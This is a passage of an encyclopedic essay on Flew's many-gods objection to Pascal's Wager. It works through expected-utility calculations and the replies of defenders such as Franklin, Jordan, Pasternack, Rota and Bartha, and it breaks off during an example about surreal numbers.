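# Antony Flew's Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager

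## Pascal's Wager and Flew's objection

Pascal's Wager is an argument that it is prudent to bet that God exists, because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. It comes from the unfinished notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), published after his death as the *Pensées*. Pascal claims that someone who cannot tell whether God exists still has a good practical reason to live as a believer. Unlike the traditional proofs of God's existence, the Wager offers no evidence that God exists.

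The many-gods objection is that the Wager ignores other possible gods, whose rewards and punishments conflict with those of Pascal's God. The English philosopher Antony Flew (1923–2010), for decades one of the best-known defenders of atheism, presented an ambitious version of it in his 1960 essay "Is Pascal's Wager the Only Safe Bet?" He argued that for every god who might reward a way of life, there is another possible god who might punish it, so the threat of Hell gives nobody a reason to live one way instead of another.

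### The Wager as a bet

Pascal's argument in section 233 of the *Pensées*, which anthologies print as *Pascal's Wager*, starts from the premise that "Reason can decide nothing here" about whether God exists. An imagined opponent answers that the sensible course is then not to bet at all. Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." Everyone lives either as a believer or not. The stake is finite, consisting of worldly pleasures and perhaps some intellectual self-respect, since Pascal admits that the religious habits he recommends will "deaden your acuteness." The prize is "an infinity of an infinitely happy life."

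Philosophers now usually write the argument as a decision table. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the rows are the choices, the columns are the ways the world might be, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Comparing the rows requires expected utility, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a game costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player gains two dollars or loses one, each with probability 1/2, so the expected utility of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Staying out has an expected utility of 0, so a person who wants to maximize expected utility plays.

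Let p be the probability that God exists. Betting for God has the expected utility ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p). This is infinite if p is above zero, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinite, and subtracting a finite loss leaves it infinite. Betting against God has the expected utility f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. So betting for God has the higher expected utility, however small p is, as long as it isn't zero.

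A finite prize helps show why the size of the prize matters in Pascal's argument. Suppose the probability of God is one in a billion and a religious life would reduce a person's happiness by 1,000 units. Any prize over a trillion units would outweigh that loss. If a doubter lowers the probability, a larger prize makes the bet worthwhile again. An infinite prize is large enough for every positive probability, so lowering the probability defeats the bet only if the doubter lowers it to exactly zero, which few people who call themselves unsure would do.

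Pascal's readers disagree over whether the table should count the misery and Hell he describes for those who bet wrongly as a finite loss (f₂) or an infinite one. The American philosopher Michael Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, sets it at minus infinity. The choice doesn't affect Pascal's own conclusion, but it matters a good deal for Flew's objection, because Flew is concerned with threats of Hell as much as with promises of Heaven.

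In the eighteenth century, the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way, so the argument was not tied to Christianity. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, illustrates the remark with a table containing two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. If each has some positive probability, Christian belief and Muslim belief both have infinite expected utility, and the Wager gives no reason to prefer one to the other. This is a problem for the Christian apologist, but unbelief is still the worst bet of the three because the unbeliever's row contains no infinite reward. An atheist who wants to use Diderot's remark therefore needs a further argument.

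### Flew's argument

Flew's essay appeared in the *Rationalist Annual* for 1960, and he restated its argument in chapter 9 of *God and Philosophy* (1966). He later included the essay in a collection of his papers, *The Presumption of Atheism* (1976). Brown's *A defence of Pascal's wager* (1984) cites it as chapter 5 of that collection. Prometheus Books reissued the collection in the United States as *God, Freedom, and Immortality* (1984). According to Martin's 1985 review, Flew revised all the previously published essays for that volume, some of them extensively. A shorter version appears in Flew's journal article *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), which shares its title with the later book.

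Flew's fullest restatement of the objection is in *God and Philosophy*. He begins with Pascal's own premise that reason can decide nothing. If that is so, Pascal cannot have used reason to establish that there is only one god to consider, or only one who sends people to Hell. Yet the Wager has just two options, Roman Catholicism and unbelief. In the 1972 article, Flew distinguishes this complaint from the older one that Pascal forgot the agnostic, who declines to choose. Pascal had answered the older complaint by arguing that declining to choose is in practice a choice against religion, but he had no answer to the possibility of a second god.

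Flew then concedes a point that many who use the objection leave out. If only a finite number of gods sent people to Hell, the prudent bet would still be one of them, and if one were more probable than the others, it would be that one. For example, if there were three such gods and each damned everybody but his own followers, a person could escape Hell only by picking one of the three. So far, the objection defeats Pascal's argument for Catholicism in particular but not his argument against unbelief.

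Flew claims that there is no limit to the number of possible religious systems, meaning sets of claims about which ways of life are rewarded after death and which are punished. He also claims that each system has an opposite that punishes exactly what the first rewards. For any way of life, in the words of the 1984 edition, there are "possible systems demanding and penalizing that way of life." His most pointed example is a hidden God who damns all and only Catholics. Pascal can't easily object to this example, because in section 229 of the *Pensées* he laments that he sees in nature "too much to deny and too little to be sure," and a God who hides himself that well might also hide his preferences.

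Flew concludes that the threats cancel out, because for each threat of Hell for unbelievers there is an equal one for believers. A sensible person, he argues, would therefore ignore both and decide how to live on other grounds.

In the 1972 article, Flew argues differently. He writes that, on the assumption of total ignorance, none of the positive options "can by the hypothesis be awarded any measure of positive probability," and that a bet on any of them would therefore be arbitrary. If no system has a probability, there is nothing to multiply by infinity, and Pascal's calculation cannot start. But two threats cannot cancel either, because only quantities can cancel. The version with mirrored pairs is stronger, since there Flew accepts Pascal's probabilities and method and tries to use them against him.

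### Testing the cancellation

Suppose a religious system has probability p of being true. If it is true, people who follow a certain way of life gain H units of happiness after death, and people who defy it lose H. An opposite system has probability q, and if it is true, those who follow that way of life lose H and those who defy it gain H.

| | The system is true (p) | Its mirror is true (q) |
|---|---|---|
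| Follow the way of life | +H | −H |
| Defy it | −H | +H |

Following has an expected utility of pH − qH, or H(p − q), and defying has an expected utility of −H(p − q). The advantage of following over defying is therefore 2H(p − q).

If p = q, the advantage is zero, however terrible the threatened Hell may be. Flew has this case in mind, and he is right about it. But the result changes if a person assigns even slightly different probabilities. Suppose p is 0.00002, q is 0.00001, and H is one billion. Both systems are far-fetched, and their probabilities differ by only one in a hundred thousand, but the advantage of following is 2 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.00001, or 20,000 units. If the way of life reduces earthly happiness by 500 units, the advantage far outweighs the loss.

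This person could ignore the threats only if the gap between p and q were smaller than one in four million, because only then does the advantage fall below 500. If H is a trillion, the gap must be smaller than one in four billion. A rough balance between a system and its mirror is therefore not enough, and the worse the Hell, the more exact the balance must be. Duncan gets a similar result from a table in which the losers face annihilation instead of torment. When the value of Heaven is finite but as large as one likes, earthly costs become negligible and the choice depends on the difference between the two gods' probabilities.

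Pascal's prize, however, is infinite, so H is infinite and following the way of life is worth ∞ × p − ∞ × q. Each product is infinite, so this is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The difference cannot simply be zero, because infinity plus one equals infinity, and subtracting infinity from both sides would then make one equal to zero. Flew also cannot get zero by factoring the expression into ∞ × (p − q) and setting p equal to q, because that rearrangement is a rule for ordinary numbers and does not hold for infinity.

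The expression "∞ − ∞" covers three different situations, which we can distinguish by letting H grow step by step. If p equals q, the advantage of following is zero at every step. If p is slightly greater than q, the advantage grows without limit, and if p is slightly less than q, it falls without limit.

An undefined result damages Pascal's argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who gives positive probability to both infinite loss and infinite gain cannot rank the available actions by expected utility, so the Wager no longer supports betting on God. But the result also does not support Flew's advice to set the threats aside and decide on ordinary grounds, because ordinary grounds are finite, and adding a finite amount to an undefined sum leaves it undefined. Strictly, a person in this position has no verdict, rather than a verdict that the actions are equally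 good.

### Possible does not mean equally probable

To get the zero, Flew needs p to equal q, and he needs finite stakes or some treatment of infinite stakes that behaves like them. But he argues only that every system has a possible mirror with symmetrical outcomes. This may well be true, but it settles very little about probability, and it doesn't show that the two systems are equally likely. Similarly, it is possible that bread will nourish people tomorrow and possible that it will poison them, but the two possibilities don't cancel, because the first is far more likely.

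Flew's best answer is that Pascal has already conceded the point. If reason can decide nothing, no one has a reason to consider p more probable than q, and a fair-minded person should treat them alike. This answer has some merit, and it makes the objection much more effective against Pascal than against a believer who claims to have evidence. But moving from ignorance to equal probability requires a substantial assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket, which will either win or not, but whose holder would be foolish to put the chance of winning at one half. The holder, though, knows something about lotteries. When someone knows nothing, it is debatable whether they should assign equal probabilities or none at all, and Flew's argument works only if they should assign equal ones.

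Pascal also takes back some of the concession. When his opponent asks whether there is any means "of seeing the faces of the cards," he points to "Scripture and the rest." If Scripture counts as evidence, p may exceed q, in which case the cancellation fails. But the Wager then needs the kind of evidence it seemed to do without, and a Catholic who wants to use it has to show that the evidence favors the Catholic God over his mirror.

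An unlimited number of religious systems need not be equally probable, because infinitely many unequal probabilities can still add up to one: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If each system in an infinite list is followed by its mirror, and these probabilities are assigned in order, the first system has 1/2 and its mirror 1/4, while the next has 1/8 and its mirror 1/16. Each original is then twice as probable as its mirror, and the originals together hold two-thirds of the probability. The first pair alone leaves an advantage of H/2.

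An infinite list of gods makes it harder to treat them all equally. If each god had a probability of one in a million, the probabilities of the first million and one would add up to more than 1, and any other positive figure leads to the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* conclude that someone who favors none of infinitely many gods over the others must give each an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Infinity multiplied by an infinitesimal may be a modest finite number, in which case betting on God no longer has an infinite advantage. The sheer number of gods can hurt Pascal's argument in this way, but this relies on treating the gods as equally probable, which is the assumption in question.

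Flew's objection depends more on opposition between gods than on their number. The philosopher James Cargile imagined, for each real number, a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. These infinitely many gods do not threaten Pascal's argument if each of them saves believers who have never thought about his favorite number. A hundred gods who all punish unbelief do not help the case for unbelief either. But when the stakes are finite, a single mirror with the same probability as the original cancels it completely. If H is the same throughout, the result depends only on the total probability of the systems that reward a way of life and the total probability of those that punish it, so a longer list matters only if it changes the gap between those totals.

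### Martin's argument for not believing

Martin pointed out that Flew did not need infinitely many possible gods to refute Pascal, because one extra god is enough. In a footnote to the 1983 paper, he writes that whether there are infinitely many is "another question." His extra god, the Perverse Master, punishes with infinite torment anyone who believes in any supernatural being, himself included, and rewards with infinite bliss anyone who believes in none. Since the Perverse Master is logically possible, Martin gives him a positive probability and adds a column for him to the table.

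| | God exists (p₁) | The Perverse Master exists (p₂) | Neither exists (p₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | −∞ | a finite loss, z |
| Believe in the Perverse Master | −∞ | −∞ | a finite value, x |
| Believe in neither | −∞ | ∞ | a finite gain, y |

Belief in the Perverse Master is clearly the worst choice. In the other two rows, Martin cancels the infinite entries, which leaves only the last column, where unbelief brings a small gain and belief a small loss. Flew had concluded that people should withhold their bets, but Martin concludes that they have a positive reason not to believe. Like Pascal's reason for believing, it is based on benefit rather than evidence.

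The cancelling is the weak point, and it is weaker here than in Flew because Martin sets ∞ × p₁ − ∞ × p₂ at zero without assuming that p₁ and p₂ are equal. If a finite H replaces infinity, the table instead favours belief in God over unbelief whenever 2H(p₁ − p₂) is greater than (y + z) × p₃. With the figures used earlier, 0.00002 for God, 0.00001 for the Perverse Master and a billion for H, unbelief would have to be worth more than 20,000 units in this life to be the better choice.

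Martin's next table adds another god, the Anti-Perverse Master, who rewards only belief in himself or in the Perverse Master. Martin writes that all the infinite values again cancel. But a believer in the Anti-Perverse Master has an infinite loss in two columns and an infinite gain in one. With a finite H and equal probabilities, the result would be a large loss, not zero.

Martin anticipates the reply that a believer could also add a god to the decision table to tip the balance back. He answers that the unbeliever can then add another, and so on indefinitely, with the infinite values cancelling "over the long run." It is hard to see why they should cancel. If each new column tips the balance and the next one restores it, there is no last column to determine the result, and Martin gives no reason for stopping after the unbeliever's turn instead of the believer's.

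If the infinities did cancel, Martin would still have to show that unbelief is the better life in a world without gods. He argues that it makes people take responsibility for their own problems, that it spares them the time and expense of worship, and that believing a falsehood is a loss in itself. He allows that believers may find comfort in a crisis, but not for long if nobody is there to help. He also thinks it fairly probable that no supernatural being exists, because supernatural hypotheses are less simple and harder to test than their rivals, and natural explanations have a long record of replacing them. Martin is now using evidence to decide how probable the godless column is. The same sort of evidence might make God more or less probable than the Perverse Master, but his table doesn't allow for that difference.

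## Replies that exclude or discount rival gods

Flew allowed that the Wager could regain its force if there were good reason to limit the list of gods. Such a limit would have to exclude the gods that James Cargile imagined in 1966, one for each real number, which is more than even an infinite list could hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them to show how easily anyone can multiply gods. They all become rivals of Pascal's God if we also suppose that each saves only the people who contemplate his number.

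Lawrence Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response*, collects other examples, including a god who requires people to step on every third sidewalk crack and one who rewards only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. Like Flew's God who damns all and only Catholics, these gods were invented only to make a philosophical point and have no tradition of worship. Nobody can argue against invented gods one at a time, so a defender of the Wager needs a general rule.

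Such a rule can exclude a rival god by setting his probability at zero, or discount him by making him less probable than Pascal's God. If the stakes are enormous but finite, even a small discount is enough. If they are infinite, a discount does not help by itself, so the defender must either set the mirror god's probability at exactly zero or add a new rule for comparing infinite rewards. A defender who relies on evidence about which gods are likely also gives up Pascal's premise that reason can decide nothing.

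### The options of Pascal's readers

In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), James Franklin says that Pascal was addressing the worldly Parisian of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Franklin thinks a decision table should contain only the options that a real decision-maker has some ground for believing, and that all others have a probability of zero. He points out that the safety committee of a nuclear power plant deals with the risks it knows about, and does not hire philosophers to develop a "many catastrophes objection" to taking precautions.

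Franklin requires people to use their own probabilities but to base them on the available evidence, and he faults anyone who has not bothered to look at it. He thinks God's existence easily meets this standard, because most people know that intelligent philosophers still debate the classical arguments for it. Nobody offers arguments for the invented gods, which the objection introduces only as possibilities.

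The philosopher Paul Saka replied in 2018, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that Pascal's peers knew of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined further religions. Saka writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* that the French had learned of Islam from the Crusades, of Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, of American religions from the voyages of the 1500s, and of Protestantism from several wars. Franklin could answer that knowing about Islam is different from thinking it might be true, and this fairly describes many Parisians. But Franklin's own standard required their probabilities to be informed, and a Parisian who dismissed Islam without looking into it did not meet that requirement.

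Franklin concedes that Pascal misdescribed even the Catholic options. Jesuits such as Antoine Sirmond held that good works might save someone who had bet against God, so unbelievers would also have a chance at the infinite reward. Pascal, who belonged to the stricter Jansenist movement, ridiculed this view instead of including it in the argument.

Franklin also says that an invented god, to whom he gives a probability of zero, could acquire a positive probability if someone found a halfway reasonable argument for him. This is impossible under the standard rule for revising probabilities, which multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the new evidence. Zero times any such factor is still zero. Franklin's zero makes more sense as "too small to bother with." Ignoring tiny probabilities is a good policy for a power plant, where a one-in-a-trillion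 accident adds almost nothing to the expected cost, but it is a strange policy for someone defending Pascal, who tells the doubter that no positive probability of an infinite reward is too small.

Franklin avoids this by replacing the infinite reward with a finite one that he labels HUGE. A person may then ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities, but an atheist may also judge the probability of God to be one of them. Franklin accepts this and relies on the decision-maker to judge honestly.

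If Franklin is right, his rule breaks the symmetry between Pascal's God and Flew's hidden God, for whom nobody has any evidence. It does not exclude a rival with real followers, such as the God of a Protestant preacher who thought the Catholic Church led people to Hell. And since the rule sorts gods by evidence, using it means giving up the premise that reason can decide nothing.

Franklin's table for an educated Westerner today therefore covers a much wider range of views than Pascal's. His illustrative probabilities are 0.7 for materialist atheism, 0.1 for the religion of the person's parents, 0.1 for a vague spirituality, 0.01 for the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta and 0.005 for Mormonism. Pascal told his reader to take holy water and have masses said, but Franklin thinks a modern reader who accepts the Wager would more likely begin a serious investigation of religion.

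### Gods with a tradition behind them

Jeff Jordan, an American philosopher who has defended the Wager, would exclude every god who lacks a living tradition. He compares ignoring invented gods to considering only heads and tails in a coin toss, which people properly do even though the coin could land on its edge or stay in the air. Generations of inquirers have tested the traditional religions, he argues, but not the invented ones, which he calls "maximally implausible."

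The coin is a poor model for the Wager, where the stakes are high. People ignore the chance that a coin will land on its edge because this is rare and little depends on it. Someone who would be shot if it did would want to know how often it happens. Drawing on the philosopher Roy Sorensen, Saka argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it seems irrational to dismiss an option one admits is possible, however unlikely, when the stakes are high enough.

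Pasternack doubts that the testing was worth much. Thomas Aquinas may have been as intelligent as Isaac Newton, but he knew less, and Newton's principle of inertia undermines Aquinas's argument that motion requires a first mover. For centuries, religious traditions also preserved the beliefs that demons cause disease and that the stars are glimmers of Heaven. Pasternack adds that under Jordan's rule, the first Christians and the first Muslims would have had to reject their own religions because those religions had no tradition yet.

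These examples show only that tradition is weak evidence, and when the stakes are enormous but finite, weak evidence is enough to favour one god of a mirrored pair over the other. But if a god wanted to keep his existence and preferences secret, as Flew's hidden God does, we should expect him to have no worshippers, scripture or theologians. The absence of a tradition is therefore hardly any evidence against him, though it counts heavily against a god who wants a following. Jordan would need another reason to think a hidden god improbable to begin with.

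Limiting the Wager to traditional religions also leaves too many options. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, criticizes Jordan's rule on anthropological as well as epistemological grounds, and one of his examples is a form of Buddhism without a god. It teaches that people attain nirvana by clearing their minds of thoughts and desires, so a mind full of belief in God and love for him cannot attain it. Here a sincerely held religious system makes Pascal's recommended way of life an obstacle to salvation. But it doesn't reward ordinary unbelief, since an atheist whose mind is full of thoughts about money also misses nirvana. The example therefore weakens Jordan's claim that the Wager favors traditional theism over everything else, but it gives little help to an unbeliever who wants to remain one.

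Like Franklin, Jordan gives up Pascal's premise that reason can decide nothing about God. If the approval of earlier generations makes one god more likely than another, reason can help us choose between them.

### The simplest god

William Lycan and George Schlesinger (1989) tried to discount rival gods the way scientists choose among theories that fit the observations equally well, by preferring the simplest. They claim that the simplest god is an "absolutely perfect" one, because his perfection implies all the other qualities that believers traditionally attribute to God, such as unlimited knowledge and power. Any other god needs further description. Someone who proposes a god devoted to the number 17, for example, has to say why that god prefers 17 to 18 and how powerful the god is, and each answer makes the hypothesis more complicated and therefore less probable.

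In *Betting on God* (1999), Bradley Armour-Garb replies that this strategy fails. He describes the rival gods as equally probable and denies that we can use the methods of empirical science to choose among them. There is good reason to share his doubt. Scientists who prefer a simple theory can test its predictions, and a long record of success supports their preference. Nobody has a comparable record of simple theories about the afterlife turning out to be correct.

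Even if simpler gods are more probable, the argument compares a perfect god with an eccentric one, whereas a mirrored pair consists of two religious systems that disagree about who is saved. A perfect God would not obviously require Catholic belief. To get Pascal's system, Lycan and Schlesinger must add that he rewards those who live as Catholics, and a critic can just as briefly add that he rewards those who refuse to believe without evidence. They might reply that a perfect God would be too good to damn people for their creed, but then he would also be too good to damn them for lacking one. The appeal to simplicity therefore works well against Cargile's gods but hardly at all against a careful mirror. It also requires us to rank the gods by reason, contrary to Pascal's premise.

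Armour-Garb believes that the many-gods problem has a different solution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Jordan among those who hold that the Wager at least supports theism in general, even if it cannot select a religion. This conclusion is more modest than Pascal's and avoids having to choose between Catholicism and Islam. But Flew's argument extends beyond competition among believers, so a god who rewards honest doubters is enough to revive it, as is a Buddhism that treats belief as an obstacle. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rival source of infinite reward needn't be a god, since a machine that gave everyone infinite pleasure, whatever they believed, would be enough.

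### Rules internal to betting

Pasternack noticed that these defenses all rely on something outside the Wager. An atheist has no reason to trust a religious tradition, so a defense that relies on one will persuade mainly people who already believe. He therefore looks for rules that anyone who uses a decision table must already accept, whatever they think about religion. He does not expect any single rule to defeat the objection, so he plans to weaken it gradually by ruling out one kind of god at a time.

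Pasternack's first rule is that a god must treat everyone who makes the same choice in the same way. This excludes trickster gods such as the Norse Loki, who might save one devoted follower and damn the next on a whim. Pasternack argues that nobody can fill in the decision table without a stable link between choice and outcome. But the rule excludes less than he suggests. If a trickster saved half of his followers at random, a follower could calculate an expected utility from those odds. If his behavior has no odds at all, that is a reason not to bet on him, but not a reason to remove him from the table. Pasternack's own table has a question mark in every row of the trickster's column, so if the trickster has any chance of existing, the value of every choice is in doubt.

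Pasternack's second rule is that the outcome must depend on the choice. Universalism, the doctrine that God saves everyone, fails this rule. Betting on universalism gains nothing if it is true, because the atheist and the Catholic are saved as well, and risks everything if a stricter god exists. This is a sound reason not to bet on universalism, but it does not affect Flew's argument, which concerns gods who treat people differently.

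Under the third rule, a bettor must be able to trust their own reasoning. Pasternack imagines René Descartes's evil deceiver in charge of the afterlife, rewarding those who believe in him while constantly distorting their arithmetic and concepts. Anyone who chose this god would be accepting that the calculation behind the choice was unreliable. Pasternack calls this a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of making a claim conflicts with the claim itself. He treats a god who forbids wagering in a similar way, since nobody can sincerely wager on a god who punishes wagering. But such a god could harm a bettor who does not believe in him. The bettor only has to admit that he might exist, and there is no contradiction in thinking "there may be a god who punishes people for doing what I am doing now."

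The fourth rule covers the hardest cases, gods that are consistent, discriminating and honest but care about something trivial. Pasternack's example is a god who saves only those who wear purple slippers indoors. One can generate infinitely many such gods by varying the exact wavelength of purple, much as Cargile did with numbers. To exclude them, Pasternack uses Immanuel Kant's argument that practical reason must presuppose a just universe in which happiness matches moral worth. A universe where a god damns kind people for not wearing purple slippers is unjust, so a person cannot accept such a universe while reasoning about what to do. Pasternack acknowledges that other accounts of practical reason exist and that this rule works only if Kant's, or something like it, is correct.

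Flew's God who damns all and only Catholics passes the first three tests. He treats all Catholics alike, his verdict depends on how a person lives, and although he hides, he need not interfere with anyone's arithmetic. He might fail only the demand for justice, since it seems unjust to damn a generous person for being a Catholic. But it seems equally unjust to damn a generous person for not being one. Pasternack suggests that a traditional believer can defend religious requirements by appealing to the great value of a right relationship with God. A defender of Flew's God can likewise say that he values intellectual honesty and regards Catholic worship as a serious insult. The demand for justice therefore excludes both gods or neither, depending on whether such explanations are acceptable.

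Pasternack's rules therefore do not rule out this mirrored pair. They come closer than the earlier replies to keeping Pascal's premise, because they do not require evidence about which god exists. Pasternack admits he has not given a complete rebuttal, but he thinks critics must now test each god they invent against these rules. That demand is reasonable, and Flew's example satisfies the rules.

### Evidence for one religion

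Michael Rota, an American philosopher, openly abandons the usual Wager's premise that a tiny chance is enough. Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, argues that for anyone who reasonably gives Christianity a probability of at least one half, it is rational to commit to a Christian life and irrational not to. In *Why You Can Still Bet Your Life on Christ*, published in Christianity Today, he describes a person raised in a cult who is almost sure that its teaching is false but stays because they fear Hell. Rota considers staying a tragic mistake, though Pascal's own reasoning would seem to recommend it.

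If Christianity has a probability of one half, a rival god with the opposite rewards and punishments could cancel it only if its probability were also one half, which would leave none for atheism or any other religion. Suppose instead that atheism has a probability of 0.4 and all other religions together have 0.1. Even if every one of those religions rewarded exactly what Christianity punishes and punished what it rewards, living as a Christian would still have an advantage of 2H(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.8H.

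Rota doesn't need an infinite reward either. He cites research by Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam on life satisfaction in the United States. Their model predicted that 28.2 percent of weekly churchgoers would be "extremely satisfied" with their lives, compared with 19.6 percent of people who never attend services. If religious people are no worse off in this life, a bet with an even chance of Heaven is clearly worth taking. However, the figures are correlations, and they concern attendance at services in general, so they don't favor Christianity over its rivals.

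Rota's reply now depends on whether the evidence supports a probability of one half for Christianity. He relies on a cosmological argument, the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, and historical arguments for the resurrection of Jesus. In a friendly review of Rota's book, Jordan (2017) raises several doubts about the cosmological argument. Rota claims that the collection of all things that might not have existed must have a cause outside itself. Jordan answers that it may be necessary for some such things to exist even though none of them individually had to, just as a horse race must have a winner although no particular horse must win. On the historical evidence, Duncan notes that the Gospels contain inconsistencies and that people who were not eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events. Both criticisms make a probability of one half harder to reach for someone who starts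 out undecided, though neither refutes Christianity.

Rota also gives the Wager a much smaller role. As Jordan observes, Pascal probably meant to show first that theism is a better bet than atheism and then to argue for Christianity from miracles and prophecies. Rota starts with the evidence and uses the bet only to get people to act once they are half convinced. For agnostics who think Christianity is possible but unlikely, he recommends investigating religion seriously, as Franklin does.

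### Religions a person cannot seriously consider

The philosopher Samuel Lebens asks which options a person may be blamed for ignoring. He imagines a Jewish Pascal, Baruch Pascalberg, who addresses undecided Jews. For many of them, becoming a Christian is unthinkable because it would cut them off from their community and betray ancestors who made great sacrifices to remain Jewish. Lebens argues that such people are blameless, and perhaps even praiseworthy, if they leave Christianity out of their practical reasoning unless the evidence for it is overwhelming. They can still consider every religion in a philosophy seminar, but they don't have to do so when deciding how to live. They then wager only between Jewish observance and secular life, just as Christians and Muslims in the same position wager between their own religions and unbelief.

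This reply keeps Pascal's premise better than any of the others, because loyalty shortens the list of gods and reason does not have to rank them. It also explains how someone could know about a rival religion and still reasonably exclude it, which Franklin does not make clear.

But Lebens removes the God who damns Jews for remaining Jewish from a person's deliberations without making that God any less probable. If that God exists, Jews who were blameless for ignoring him will still be damned. Pascal's argument was about prudence, and a person can be blameless and still make a disastrous bet. Also, if loyalty entitles a believer to ignore other religions, it should entitle a committed atheist to ignore all of them. Lebens recognizes that some secular Jews would find religious observance as unthinkable as conversion, and he does not address his Wager to them.

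## Replies that choose between infinite rewards by probability

A defender of the Wager can also keep the rival gods in the table and deny that all bets on them are equally good. Duncan's table has one god who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. To set up the problem, he adds a skeptic-favoring god who saves people who believe in no god and annihilates those who believe in one.

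| | A god saves only Christians | A god saves only Muslims | A god saves only unbelievers | There is no god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose non-belief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Each row has one infinite entry, so every choice has infinite expected utility if each god has some positive probability. Flew conceded that a finite list of gods would make one of them the prudent bet, but three gods are enough to block that conclusion here, because one of them rewards unbelief. This holds even if the unbeliever thinks that god is possible but unlikely.

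The idea predates Flew. According to Duncan, Jordan traces its use against Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898, and David Hume had already suggested that a God who took offense at human follies would spare only the philosophical skeptics. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, describe a godless version that Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober raised in 1994, in which undiscovered laws of nature would give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

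Duncan calls this form of the many-gods objection "ambitious" because it requires only that the skeptic-favoring god have a positive probability, however small. Like Pascal, the ambitious objector holds that the size of the probability does not matter.

### Why the tie is hard to accept

Duncan uses two lotteries to argue that the size of the probability must matter. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. The first ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the second if they draw the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone would choose the first ticket. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, so the standard calculation gives no reason to prefer a chance of 999,999 in a million to one in a million, yet it is very hard to believe that a sensible person would be indifferent.

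The same tie arises with only one god. Suppose someone tosses a coin and resolves to believe in God only if it lands heads. This halves the chance of salvation, but half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as believing outright. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, develops this problem from earlier work by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. He adds that a person who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer, like any other action, also has infinite expected utility.

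If a method of calculation makes every action equally good, Pascal's premises no longer favor belief. An objector who uses that method to defend unbelief has the same problem. Both sides need a better method, and any method that ranks belief above tossing a coin to decide whether to believe will probably also rank the more probable of two gods above the less probable one.

### From a rule to a theory

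The simplest repair is the probability tie-breaker, which George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 and Jordan also adopted. Under this rule, a person choosing among bets of infinite expected utility should take the one most likely to win the infinite reward. Believing outright is then better than tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, and someone facing Duncan's three gods should bet on the most probable one. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that Pascal never stated it, so Pascal's own argument remains invalid.

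The tie-breaker also depends only on the chance of Heaven. Suppose one way of life offers a 50 percent chance of Heaven and a 50 percent chance of Hell, and another offers a 49 percent chance of Heaven and a 51 percent chance of annihilation. The tie-breaker would favor the first, which seems reckless. Strictly, it doesn't apply here, because if Hell is infinitely bad, the first option's expected utility is undefined rather than infinite.

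Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, answers the complaint that the tie-breaker is ad hoc by deriving it from a general theory. He compares outcomes by asking which gambles a person would accept, instead of assigning salvation a value of its own. For example, salvation is infinitely better than a fortune if the person would give up the fortune for any chance of salvation, however small, even though losing the gamble would leave them with a much poorer outcome. Bartha calls that poorer outcome the base-point.

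On a scale where salvation counts as 1, every earthly outcome counts as 0. If God has probability q, betting on God is worth q, and tossing a coin to decide whether to bet is worth q/2. With two possible gods, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, the bets are worth 0.02 and 0.01, and betting on neither is worth 0 unless some other possibility rewards unbelief. Bartha accepts that atheism would be the prudent choice if Mougin and Sober's afterlife were probable enough.

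Bartha's theory requires giving up continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. A person who would trade any fortune for the slightest chance of salvation violates the axiom, because they prefer every gamble with some chance of salvation to the fortune. Bartha also assumes finitely many options and no infinitesimal probabilities. He admits that the argument has no force for people who do not already value salvation this way, so it can show that these values are consistent but can't persuade anyone to adopt them.

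### Infinite numbers that behave like ordinary ones

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) keep infinite values but replace ∞ with the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers. These include all the ordinary numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones, and the usual rules of arithmetic apply to all of them. If ω is an infinite surreal number, ω + 1 is larger than ω, half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is zero.

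Their example has three gods. Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns the rest. An ordinary life has a utility of 100.

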